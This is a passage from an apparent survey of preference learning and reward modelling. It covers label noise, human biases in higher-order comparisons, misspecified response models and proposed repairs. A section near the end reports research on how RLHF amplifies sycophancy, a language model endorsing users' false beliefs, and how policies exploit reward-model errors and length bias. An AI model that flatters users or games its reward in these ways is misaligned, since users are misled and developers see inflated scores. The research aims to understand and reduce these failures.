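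Wu's third experiment shows the same contrast between ranking and size. He trained reward models on about 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF after randomly swapping 0% to 50% of the labels. The average score difference between chosen and rejected responses halved with 16% of the labels swapped for DeBERTa, a small model, and with 33% swapped for Gemma, a larger one. Yet swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy on new pairs by less than one percentage point. DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% of the labels swapped, and fell to chance only at 50%.

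Accuracy is therefore a poor warning sign. The test labels also contain human errors, which limit the measured accuracy of even a perfect model. Models trained with more swaps also relied more on superficial features. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 without swaps to 0.29 with 30% swaps.

Wu found that consistent errors on close pairs are dangerous, but this doesn't show that random errors on them are. Reversing the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas random error near a tie would reverse about half of them, which removes information about those pairs without teaching the model the opposite.

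In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained on a different dataset also scored gradually lower on standard tests as the share of random labels increased. Accuracy on safety questions held up well even under heavy noise, perhaps because the better response is more obvious there.

Real noise is unlikely to be spread evenly over all pairs. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast two requests. One asks to move a meeting to 10 AM, and few people would prefer a response that moves it to 2 PM. The other receives one response offering practical help and another offering sympathy, and people could reasonably disagree about which is better. Pan and colleagues prove that when noise rates differ in this way, ordinary training measures the wrong thing, because each item adds an error in proportion to its noise rate. To correct this, they use the corrected score described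 above with a separate noise rate for each item. The learner generally can't work out those rates from noisy answers alone, so it needs a small set of reliable labels, such as expert labels or answers to repeated questions. They developed the method for ratings of single responses, and the correction is exact only if the estimated rates are right.

The amount of noise in real datasets is also uncertain. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. If two people each made independent errors at that rate, they would agree only 52% of the time, well below the 63% agreement reported for the dataset. The estimate could be nearly right only if one of the two made almost no errors.

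### From the reward model to the trained policy

People usually use a reward model to train or select a *policy*, the program that produces the responses. This step can magnify errors, because it favours responses with high scores, and a score may be high by mistake. Suppose errors in the scores vary as much as true quality does, and both are normally distributed. If the policy generates many responses and the one with the highest score is kept, on average half of that response's apparent advantage over a typical response is error.

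Wu tested this kind of selection on 200 prompts with 64 candidate responses each. For each prompt, Wu took the response that each reward model scored highest and evaluated it with the model trained on unswapped labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and at 50% the selected responses were no better than random ones. Yet every reward model's own scores for its selected responses rose with the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. The model used for evaluation was itself trained on noisy human labels, and Wu selected among finished responses without training a policy.

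*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that training amplifies such errors further, since the policy learns to exploit them. Direct evidence comes from a related field, where a program checks answers to maths problems and rewards the correct ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports finding no safe level of noise. Policies did measurably worse with 20% to 30% noise, and with 50% noise, several improved training algorithms still fell 3.1% to 7.3% short of ordinary training on clean data. These errors were in answer checks, so the figures may not apply to human comparisons.

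*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers flipped preference labels for a simulated four-legged robot. Every method that learned from preferences performed worse as the share of flipped labels approached 50%.

The same paper examines human comparisons of a robot hand handling a pen. People's choices contradicted the task's true reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in the other, which the paper attributes to exceptionally noisy labels. But if random error made each answer wrong less than half the time, most answers in a large dataset would still be right. More likely, people were judging something other than the reward, such as where the hand was heading. More answers of the same kind would then make the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

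## How does systematic error reach the learned decision rule?

Rob-Comptron removes noise by repeating queries to find the answer a person gives more than half the time. Bhatia and colleagues assume that this answer is right.

A strong bias makes that assumption false but doesn't increase the number of repeats needed for a stable majority. That number depends on the error rate η through (1 − 2η)², which is the same at 85% as at 15%. The majority therefore settles on Ben's wrong answers as quickly as it would on a careful person's right ones.

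### A bias that grows with the order

Suppose 30% of images are of type A, with a utility gap of 1, and 70% are of type B, with a utility gap of 0.48. The learner can choose between two rules, each right on only one type. The rule for B gains 0.7 × 0.48 = 0.336 in utility and the rule for A gains 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, so the rule for B is better by 0.036.

Suppose the person gives n copies of an image √n times the weight of one copy, so four copies count as two. People in the surveys about birds and wilderness responded to quantity even less than this. The table shows Comptron's queries about type B at three orders, without noise (own calculations).

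| Order | Query | True totals | Totals as the person weighs them | Are the B images worth at least as much? | Estimate of B's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 of B against 1 of A | 0.96 against 1 | 0.68 against 1 | No (right) | 0.5 |
| 8 | 4 of B against 2 of A | 1.92 against 2 | 0.96 against 1.41 | No (right) | 0.5 |
| 8 | 4 of B against 1 of A | 1.92 against 1 | 0.96 against 1 | No (wrong) | 0.25 |
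| 16 | 8 of B against 4 of A | 3.84 against 4 | 1.36 against 2 | No (right) | 0.5 |
| 16 | 8 of B against 2 of A | 3.84 against 2 | 1.36 against 1.41 | No (wrong) | 0.25 |
| 16 | 8 of B against 1 of A | 3.84 against 1 | 1.36 against 1 | Yes (right) | 0.25 |

At order 4, the learner values the rule for B at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and correctly picks it. At orders 8 and 16, it values the same rule at 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, picks the rule for A and loses 0.036. If the answers had come from someone who added correctly, the learner would have estimated 0.5 and picked the right rule at all three orders.

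The learner would even have done better without higher-order queries. With labels alone, it would have chosen the rule with fewer mistakes, which is the rule for B.

Raising the order further does not reduce the loss. When the answers are correct, the excess risk is guaranteed to be at most 0.0375 at order 16 and 0.019 at order 32. The loss is 0.036 at both orders, which is just within the first bound but above the second.

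Repeating the query that goes wrong at order 8 makes the learned rule worse. The query looks like a near-tie to this person, 0.96 against 1, so with a little noise they might give the wrong answer only 60% of the time. Noise therefore gives the learner some chance of getting the right answer by luck, and taking the majority of repeated answers reduces that chance. Suppose the learner measures type B once and gets every other answer right. It then learns the wrong rule 60% of the time with a single answer to this query, 83% of the time with the majority of 21 answers, and 98% of the time with the majority of 101. The expected loss rises from 0.022 to 0.035 (own calculations).

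The success at order 4 was also partly luck, because Comptron rounds its estimates up and here the rounding offset the bias. If B's gap were 0.40, the rule for A would be better by 0.02. Comptron would then find the better rule at order 8 with the biased person, but only at order 64 with someone who adds correctly (own calculations). A bias does harm when it pushes an estimate past the point where the choice of rule changes, but it can help when it pushes the other way.

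### What a very high order would teach

We can work out where the estimates end up as the order rises. Let r be the true ratio of an instance's gap to the largest gap, and suppose that n copies count as n^α. An α of 1 means correct adding, and the person in the example has an α of 0.5. When Comptron compares k/2 copies of the instance with m copies of the one with the largest gap, the person prefers to get the first group right if

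(k/2)^α × r ≥ m^α.

Raising both sides to the power 1/α gives

(k/2) × r^(1/α) ≥ m.

Someone who adds correctly would give these same answers if the true ratio were r^(1/α). Comptron's estimate therefore lies between r^(1/α) and r^(1/α) + 2/k. A higher order shrinks only the 2/k term, so the estimate approaches r^(1/α) instead of the true ratio.

The next table shows that number for three ratios (own calculations). The last row is the postbox measured against the stop sign, 0.2/0.9.

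| True ratio | α = 0.9 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The bias causes the largest relative errors in the values of instances that matter little individually, but these can still decide which rule is best if there are many of them. In the example with types A and B, the learner picks the wrong rule if it estimates B's ratio to be below 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. At high orders this happens for any α below about 0.87. A person with that α counts ten copies as 7.4, which is a mild bias compared with the survey evidence.

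The loss can be much larger than 0.036. If type A makes up 15% of images and type B makes up 85% with a gap of 0.41, a person with an α of 0.5 leads the learner to the wrong rule at every sufficiently high order, and the loss is 0.20 (own calculation). The regret is again constant, which is the problem higher-order comparisons were supposed to solve.

The damage is smaller when the learner can choose from a smooth range of rules. For example, the simulated road-sign classifier from the section on confusion matrices can use any threshold. One missed stop sign is as bad as 4.5 misread postboxes, but at a high order the learner estimates the ratio at about 20, so it lowers the threshold from 0.18 to 0.05. In every 100 images, the classifier then misses 0.4 stop signs instead of 1.9 and misreads 30 postboxes instead of 17. The car stops too often but doesn't switch to the opposite policy, and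 the total loss rises from 5.1 to 6.5 (own calculations).

A person with a ratio of 0.48 and an α of 0.5 answers every query of this form exactly like a person with a ratio of 0.23 who adds correctly, so the bias can't be detected from the answers. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that researchers should ask whether behaviour can reveal a person's bias at all before they ask how to model it. Comptron's queries can't reveal this one because they never put two kinds of mistake in the same list. Queries with mixed lists might, because the biased person would rather accept two mistakes of type A (√2 = 1.41) than one of each type (1 + 0.48 = 1.48), assuming they add across types. No one who adds correctly would choose this way if type B matters less to them than type A.

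### Averaging and counting

Some people may judge the mistakes in a list by their average. The average gap of eight identical images is the same as the gap of one, so such a person answers each of Comptron's measuring queries as if it compared one image of type B with one of type A, however many copies it contains. The answers show the learner only that A matters more, which a query of order 2 had already shown.

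Comptron treats each of these answers as new information and halves its estimate after each one until the estimate reaches 2/k. Someone who judges a list by its worst mistake has the same effect. A person who counts mistakes, like Ben, keeps the estimate at 1, because the copies of the instance that Comptron is measuring always outnumber the others and so he always says they are worth more.

| How the person judges a list | Estimate at order 4 | Order 8 | Order 16 | Rule picked at orders 8 and 16 |
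|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds correctly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | B (right) |
| Counts n copies as √n | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | A (wrong) |
| Averages the mistakes, or looks at the worst | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | A (wrong) |
| Counts the mistakes | 1 | 1 | 1 | B (right) |

Ben's answers lead to the right rule only because type B is both more common and important enough. In effect, these answers turn the learner back into an ordinary classifier that minimises the number of mistakes.

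If the learner knew that α was 0.5 for people who count copies as √n, it could take the square root of 0.23 and recover the true ratio of 0.48. It can't recover anything from people who average, because gaps of 0.48 and 0.99 produce identical answers.

### How sensitive is the learner to a wrong response model?

In all these cases, the learner goes wrong because its response model doesn't describe how the person answers. No response model is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small or a large error in what the learner infers.

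Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this question for demonstrations rather than comparisons. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a person demonstrates a task, such as steering a vehicle, and the learner looks for the reward that best explains what they did. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the response model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the behaviour it predicts and the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the two match.

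They show that no model error is small enough to be safe in every case. When actions can vary continuously, they can take any set of demonstrations and any assumed model and construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model as little as one likes, but whose reward the learner infers with more than half the largest possible squared error.

An example in their appendix shows how a tiny model error can badly mislead the learner. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown setting θ determines whether low or high numbers earn more. The person is unbiased unless θ is close to 0, in which case they greatly overrate a tiny region around the number 1. The learner sees the person pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1, when it is actually close to 0. The model error is tiny because the region is so narrow. If the region is a trillionth wide, fewer than one pick in a thousand falls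 inside it (own calculation).

Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial because it places the bias at exactly the points the learner happens to observe, and they doubt it would occur in practice. It also needs continuous actions, whereas a comparison has only two answers.

Even so, a few mistakes can greatly change what a learner infers from comparisons. Suppose a person would give the right answer 99.9% of the time, but occasionally pressing the wrong button lowers this to 99%. Under Bradley–Terry, the learner infers a difference of 4.6 between the options instead of 6.9 (own calculation), so an error of less than one percentage point reduces the inferred difference by a third.

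The good news is a bound that holds when behaviour is *strongly log-concave* in the reward. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. In that case,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × model error,

where c measures how sharply the likelihood of the behaviour falls as one moves away from the best-fitting reward. The reasoning is fairly short. The learner picks the reward that makes the behaviour most likely under its model. On average, the true reward can fit worse than this only by as much as the model is wrong. Since the fit gets worse at a guaranteed rate with distance, the true reward can't be far away.

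Log-concavity can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give the example of a small grid in which going up is the best move when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Even when log-concavity holds, c may be small. For a single Bradley–Terry comparison, the corresponding quantity is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing the first option. It is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 for an answer that is 99% certain, so the 99% certain answer allows about 25 times as much error (own calculation).

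The bound guarantees accuracy only when the model error is small, and the same bias in combining instances produces a larger error as the order rises. Suppose the person who counts n copies as √n makes Bradley–Terry errors, with utilities multiplied by 5 as in earlier examples. If the query has one image of each type, a model that assumes correct adding predicts the person's answers perfectly. With four images of type B against one of type A, the model predicts that the person will favour the B images 99% of the time, but the actual rate is 45%, a divergence of 1.9. With eight against two, the divergence is 4.6 (own calculations).

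Hong and colleagues also bound the model error itself for two common biases, false beliefs about how the world works and *myopia*, the habit of giving too little weight to later rewards. These bounds are too loose to be reassuring. In their simulated grid tasks, the bound for false beliefs allows a model error about 75,000 times the size of the false belief (own calculation from their settings).

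Their experiments are more encouraging. In the grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the error in the reward grew less than proportionally with the model error. They also collected ten people's demonstrations of the game. These people tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the learner's model came to resemble them, its estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily.

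But the intermediate models were mixtures of an ideal pilot and a copy of the human players, so every step moved the model directly towards the truth. Adding a plausible but mistaken psychological theory to a response model may not bring it closer to the truth.

### Less hopeful results

Other researchers find inverse reinforcement learning more fragile. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive the exact conditions under which behaviour can depart from the assumed model without the error in the inferred reward exceeding a given threshold. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

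The disagreement is partly about how to measure an error in the reward. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between the true and inferred numbers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues against this measure because it can put very different rewards close together and similar ones far apart.

Utility gaps of 1 and 0.48 are far from gaps of 0.5 and 0.24, but both sets rank every pair of rules identically. Gaps of 0.010 and 0.002 are very close to gaps of 0.002 and 0.010, but the order of importance is reversed. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist than the simple distance between gaps. They chose it because the learner may use the reward in a new environment, and in some environments small disagreements lead to large losses. For a learner that has to choose a decision rule for a known mix of instances, the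 relevant measure is excess risk, which their theorem doesn't bound directly.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies learning from people's comparisons of stretches of behaviour when the learner has a slightly wrong picture of the situation in which each stretch took place. The error in the learned reward has two parts, one from the limited number of comparisons and one from the wrong picture, and collecting more comparisons reduces only the first. The people in this setting may answer perfectly, but a bias in their answers would also leave an error that more data can't remove.

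### Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality

A learner that treats a biased person as merely noisy may do worse than one that ignores the person. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this in *Human irrationality* with simulated people whose true rewards they knew. They gave these people biases including myopia, optimism, an illusion of control over chance events, and a tendency to care only about the most intense moment. Learners then tried to infer the rewards from the people's behaviour in small random decision problems, a grid, and a driving simulator.

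The learner's inferences were usually good when it modelled the bias correctly, but much worse when it treated the errors as random. This mistake did more harm than the biases themselves, and sometimes the learner would have done better to keep its initial guess and ignore the behaviour.

In one of their grids, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. A learner that assumes the person is far-sighted but noisy concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one. Similarly, in the example with types A and B, the learner did worse with the biased answers at order 8 than with labels alone.

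Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative if the learner models it correctly. In the driving simulator, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward was, while one who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The learner assigned the true reward a probability of about 50% after observing the short-sighted driver, compared with 25% after observing the other driver, which is no better than a guess among the four possible rewards (own calculations from the reported scores).

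The learner may not need to know the bias exactly. In many of the simulations, it was enough to assume the right type of bias with the wrong strength, or even a related type of short-sightedness. This suggests that, for higher-order comparisons, using a rough value of α could be much better than assuming that people add correctly. In the example with types A and B, a learner that assumed an α of 0.7 would turn 0.23 into 0.36, which is closer to 0.48 but still below 0.43, so it would choose the wrong rule. If it assumed 0.55, it would get 0.45 and choose the right one (own calculations).

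These results come from simulated people with one bias each. Real people probably have several, and the learner would have to identify them before it could benefit.

### How training amplifies a bias towards agreement

The discussion so far has assumed that the learner chooses a rule once. Training a policy on a reward model can magnify random errors, and it can also turn a slight bias in the labels into a strong tendency in the policy. The best-studied case is *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false.

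Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how this happens. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response y to a prompt x by an amount that depends on its reward:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β × reward of y),

where β is the strength of the optimisation. They prove that any behaviour becomes more common exactly when it goes together with high values of exp(β × reward) among the responses the model gave before training.

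Suppose that when the user is wrong, people choose an agreeing response over a correcting one 55% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, agreeing responses then get a reward 0.2 higher. Suppose also that the untrained model agrees with the user 20% of the time and that the responses don't differ in any other way. The table shows how often the trained model agrees (own calculations).

| Strength of optimisation β | Share of responses that agree |
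|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The labellers favour agreement only slightly throughout. If they instead chose the correcting response 55% of the time, the same training would nearly eliminate agreement. A small change in the labels can therefore determine whether training pushes the policy towards agreeing or correcting, and the strength of the optimisation determines how far the policy moves in that direction.

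Selecting the best of several responses can have an even stronger effect, because it depends only on how the responses rank. If every response that agrees with a false belief scores slightly higher than every response that corrects it, the best of 16 will agree 97% of the time (own calculation). Real responses differ in many other ways, which weakens the effect. A model that almost never agrees with false beliefs before training is also fairly safe, since training can only make its existing behaviors more common.

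Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's bias towards agreement to the labels. If Bradley–Terry describes the labellers correctly, agreeing responses get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one are positive. Agreeing responses can win most comparisons even when this average is negative. Suppose people compare one correction with each of ten agreeing responses. They prefer nine of these to the correction 60% of the time, but choose the tenth, which is dangerous, only 2% of the time. Agreeing responses win 54% of all the comparisons, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative (own calculation). Weak optimisation would then reduce sycophancy, but strong optimisation could increase it, because training would avoid the dangerous response and favour the other nine.

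To see how common such tilts are, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of N responses, sycophancy rose with N on these prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

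This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward, but weaker evidence that human bias caused it. The experiment starts from reward models that were already trained, and some may have scored the wrong answer higher because they couldn't identify the right one. On most prompts, the reward models scored the correction higher.

Length shows a similar pattern. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), found that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer responses in the data. Some of the amplification may happen earlier, when the reward model learns from the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how strongly certain superficial features correlate with human choices and with reward models' choices, and suggests that the models may turn modest tendencies in the training data into stronger preferences.

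More data does not reliably correct systematic error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite machine learning research in which bias amplification depended on the model's capacity, the length of training and the amount of data, but did not shrink steadily as the data grew.

It is also unclear why labellers would favour agreement. They may find it kinder or more supportive, even when they know the user is wrong. Or they may share the user's mistaken belief and choose the response they think is true. Shapira and colleagues suggest that shared mistaken beliefs should have the strongest effect when the prompt's writer also labels the responses, and conjecture that separate labellers would produce less sycophantic models. A developer could test this by having prompt writers and separate labellers label the same responses.

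## Can simpler questions, clearer presentation or better response models help?

A learner that could work out the utility gaps from order-1 answers would not need long queries and would avoid the noise and bias that come with them. This is possible in principle under the Bradley–Terry model, if the learner asks each simple question many times and counts the mistakes.

Suppose a person answers order-1 queries about two images with gaps of 1 and 0.25, and the model multiplies their utilities by 2, a factor we can call the scale. The person gives the right answer 88% of the time for the first image and 62% of the time for the second. The learner converts each share p back into a difference in utility with the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

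ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2.0 and ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.5 (own calculations).

The first number is four times the second, so the gaps have a ratio of 4 to 1. The learner finds this without asking about two images together or knowing the scale, which multiplies both gaps and so cancels out.

This takes many answers because percentages settle slowly, and repeated queries are expensive. The estimate of 0.5 would typically be off by about 0.2 with 100 independent answers about the second image, and by about 0.07 with 1,000 (own calculations).

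The more serious problem is that the scale may differ between the images, for example if the second is easier to judge because it is sharper.

| Image | Gap | Scale | Gap × scale | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| Second, as hard to judge as the first | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Second, easier to judge | 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 88% |

In the last case the learner gets 88% for both images, so it treats them as equally important. More answers only increase its confidence in this estimate. If a third of all images are like the first and two thirds are like the second, the learner will choose a rule that gets the first kind wrong, because that rule makes fewer mistakes. This rule loses 0.33 in utility on average, while the opposite rule loses 0.17 (own calculations).

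Real answers probably carry some information about the stakes, but not enough to rely on. Boerstler and colleagues found only a moderate link between how consistently people answered and how much the two patients differed, and in most of Swait and Adamowicz's surveys the scale changed with the complexity of the question. Answer frequencies are also little help when mistakes are very rare, as with the spelling error and the dangerous medical advice.

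Repeating one order-2 query a few times can reveal the problem. If the gaps were equal, the person would choose getting the first image right as often as getting the second right. With gaps of 1 and 0.25 and a scale of 2, they would choose the first image 82% of the time (own calculation). A learner could therefore get rough estimates from order-1 answers and check them with short comparisons across instances.

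### Decisions under uncertainty

A single instance can also reveal the stakes if the person doesn't know which decision is right. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, nobody would quarantine the traveller, so the decision reveals nothing about anyone's values. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how much the person deciding cares about public health compared with individual freedom.

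The learner in their framework observes yes-or-no decisions and knows, for each one, the probability that "yes" is right. They prove that someone who minimises their expected loss says "yes" whenever this probability reaches a threshold. As in metric elicitation, the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two gaps. Suppose a person looks at blurred images that could show either a stop sign or a postbox, and says "stop sign" once the probability of a stop sign reaches 18%. The learner can then infer that the person considers missing a stop sign 4.5 times as bad as mistaking a postbox for one.

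This works because a blurred image puts both possible mistakes into one question, as a higher-order comparison does. If an image has a 20% chance of being a stop sign and an 80% chance of being a postbox, the expected utility is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 for reading it as a stop sign and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.66 for reading it as a postbox. These are the totals of 6.8 and 6.6 from the query about two stop signs and eight postboxes, divided by ten.

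The number of decisions the learner needs depends on what share of them fall near the threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number needed grows in proportion to 1/(dε), where ε is the error the learner will accept and d is the density of decisions around the threshold. If the chances were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, 200 decisions would narrow the threshold to a range about one percentage point wide on average (own calculation). If a tenth as many of the decisions fell near the threshold, the learner would need ten times as many in total. If the right decision is always obvious, d is zero and no number of decisions is enough, which is the problem with the order-1 answers about the three clusters.

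The person doesn't have to be a perfect decision-maker. For example, a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack might ignore part of the medical record. Laidlaw and Russell show that the learner can still recover the doctor's tradeoff if it is given the set of rules the doctor chooses from. Otherwise, it needs a further assumption about how similar the possible sets are.

These theorems assume that people apply their chosen rule without random error and that the learner knows the probabilities as the person sees them. If someone overestimates the chance of a stop sign by a factor of two, they will switch at 9% instead of 18%, and the learner will infer a ratio of 10 instead of 4.5 (own calculation). The approach may also just move the difficulty from judging quantities to judging probabilities. A person who gives 64 postboxes hardly more weight than 16 may do no better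 when the same tradeoffs appear as a 1.5% and a 6% chance of a stop sign.

Its advantage is that the learner can use decisions people make anyway. Laidlaw and Russell point out that people can judge a described choice differently from one they face in real life, which affects every method that asks questions.

### What a third option adds

Pairwise choice frequencies can also be misleading because they don't show how preferences are correlated. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues recall a classic example in which half of a population prefers red buses to blue ones. There is one blue bus and two red ones run by different companies, and people are evenly split between the two red ones. Every pair of buses therefore gets a 50/50 split, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts that a third of people will choose the blue bus. But everyone who prefers blue will still choose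 it, so the true share is one half.

The share of people who choose the blue bus out of three shows how closely their tastes for the two red buses are linked. If utilities are normally distributed and equal on average, this share is 33% when tastes for the red buses are unrelated, 43% when their correlation is 0.8, and 50% when they are identical (own calculations). In all three cases, people choosing between just two of the buses split evenly. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for any number of items, best-of-three answers determine both the average utilities and all the correlations, up to a common scale.

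Because the learner can now estimate how much the utilities fluctuate, it can correct for some images being easier to judge, but only among items that people compare with each other. The proof first finds the utilities in each group of three on a separate scale, then matches the scales using pairs that appear in more than one group. Three ways to label a stop sign share no pair with three ways to label a postbox, so the learner still can't tell which image matters more. To find out, it would have to mix outcomes from both images in one question, which again means comparing across instances.

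The number of answers must grow at least with the square of the number of items. The guarantee gets about 17 million times weaker each time the rarest ranking of three items becomes half as common (own calculation, ignoring logarithms). This is a worst-case bound, so a practical learner may need far fewer answers. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also report better predictions of individual preferences on existing datasets of human ratings and rankings.

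### Which errors the repairs address

All of these methods still require people to weigh one instance against another. The table lists the main proposals for improving people's answers.

| Repair | Effect on noise | Effect on bias | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing queries actively | Gets more from each answer | None | Theory, simulations and some tests on people |
| Accepting "undecided" | Avoids arbitrary answers | Avoids habits people use to settle hard cases | Simulated answers |
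| Weighting answers by estimated bias | Little | Reduces it if the learner can recognise it | Simulated labels |
| Learning people's heuristics | None | Describes it | Real choices about kidneys |
| Flexible estimators | None | None, but they prevent some errors by the learner | Simulations and real ratings |
| Training people or rewording the question | Unclear | Can reduce it | 9 or 10 people per group |
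| Showing totals | Probably reduces it | Can reduce it | About 40 people per group |

### Choosing the questions

A learner that chooses its own questions can avoid those whose answers it can already predict. Johnston and colleagues' test with critical-care rules provides some evidence that this works with people.

Ge and colleagues show why accurate predictions are weak evidence that a learner knows the weights if it doesn't choose its questions. Without noise, such a learner can become very good at predicting people's answers from a number of comparisons roughly proportional to the number of features. But it may still know nothing about the weights, for example if one option in every pair is better on every feature.

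Noise makes even prediction hard in the worst case. If every pair the learner receives is nearly a tie, each answer is nearly random, and Ge and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially as the target error shrinks. They also prove that prediction is feasible if the pairs are well spread out and few of them are near-ties.

Active choice leads the learner to ask about near-ties, which people find hardest to judge. If the person is biased, active choice only helps the learner reach the wrong balance point with fewer questions.

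### Letting people say they are undecided

Near-ties do less harm if the person can say that they can't decide. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* describes a learner that uses such answers as evidence. In its model, each thing a person cares about counts in favour of one option or the other, and the person is conflicted if these considerations are strong but nearly balanced, so that

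|support for one option − support for the other| / total support

is below some threshold. This is the ratio that Shubatt and Yang use to measure how easy a comparison is.

The same idea applies to the query about two stop signs and eight postboxes, where the ratio is 0.06. Suppose the person says "undecided" whenever the ratio is below 0.25 and the learner knows this. The learner can then infer from one "undecided" answer that a missed stop sign is between 2.4 and 6.7 times as bad as a misread postbox. If the person were forced to choose and picked the stop signs, the learner could infer only that a missed stop sign is more than 4 times as bad, and with totals this close the person might easily have picked the postboxes (own calculations).

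The paper tested the idea on simulated people who chose between candidates with five features. The learner estimated the weight of each feature. The weights added up to 1, so the total error could be at most 2. When people were moderately indecisive, a learner that used "undecided" answers had a total error of 0.014 after 100 questions. A learner that received only forced answers had an error of 0.16, even though those answers followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. A third learner, which discarded the questions people couldn't answer, had an error of 0.34. It made almost no difference whether people could say why they were undecided. Forced answers did better only when people were undecided about nearly everything.

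The forced answers were also idealised. In a separate test, the learned rule lost an average of 0.5% of the available utility when the simulated people settled undecided cases by tossing a coin, and 2.6% when they chose the candidate most similar to themselves. In the single worst decision, the losses were 21% and 39%, respectively, of the largest possible difference in utility. The bias towards similar people therefore did more damage than the noise from coin tosses.

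There is some evidence that real people would use the option. The researchers reread interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices about kidneys, and 18 of them showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying they didn't want to choose. But nobody has shown that the gains in the simulations carry over to people. Someone might say "undecided" to save effort. If a tired person said this about one stop sign and one postbox, the learner in the example would infer that a stop sign matters at most 1.7 times as much as a postbox (own calculation), far from the true 4.5. The simulated learners also chose their own questions, and "undecided" may be less informative when the questions are random.

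An "undecided" option doesn't help people whose values concern the whole decision rule. Suppose someone has to allocate two kidneys, one after the other, between a relative and a stranger. They care mostly about giving one to each, and slightly about their relative. When an order-1 query asks who should get the first kidney, their concern for equality doesn't favour either answer, because they don't know who will get the second. Their slight preference for the relative therefore decides both cases. The paper proves that a learner that assumes separate utilities for each case can't detect the concern for equality. It will give both kidneys to the relative, which is close to the worst rule by this person's standards. No other way of analysing the same answers would reveal how much they care about equality. An order-2 query could ask whether they would rather give one kidney to each.

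### Giving less weight to biased answers

When a person does give a definite answer, the learner may have reason to doubt it. Horter and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry model but give every answer its own scale β, and make β smaller if the answer looks biased. A language model reads the prompt and both responses, and estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a known reasoning error. The learner then sets

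β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k determines how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, an answer with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, while one with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02 (own calculations). An answer with a β close to zero hardly affects the learned scores, because the model expects such answers to be random.

D depends on the response the person chose, so an answer that avoids a reasoning error keeps its full weight, even if the question misleads most people. Lowering the weight of every answer to a tricky question would lose the information in such answers.

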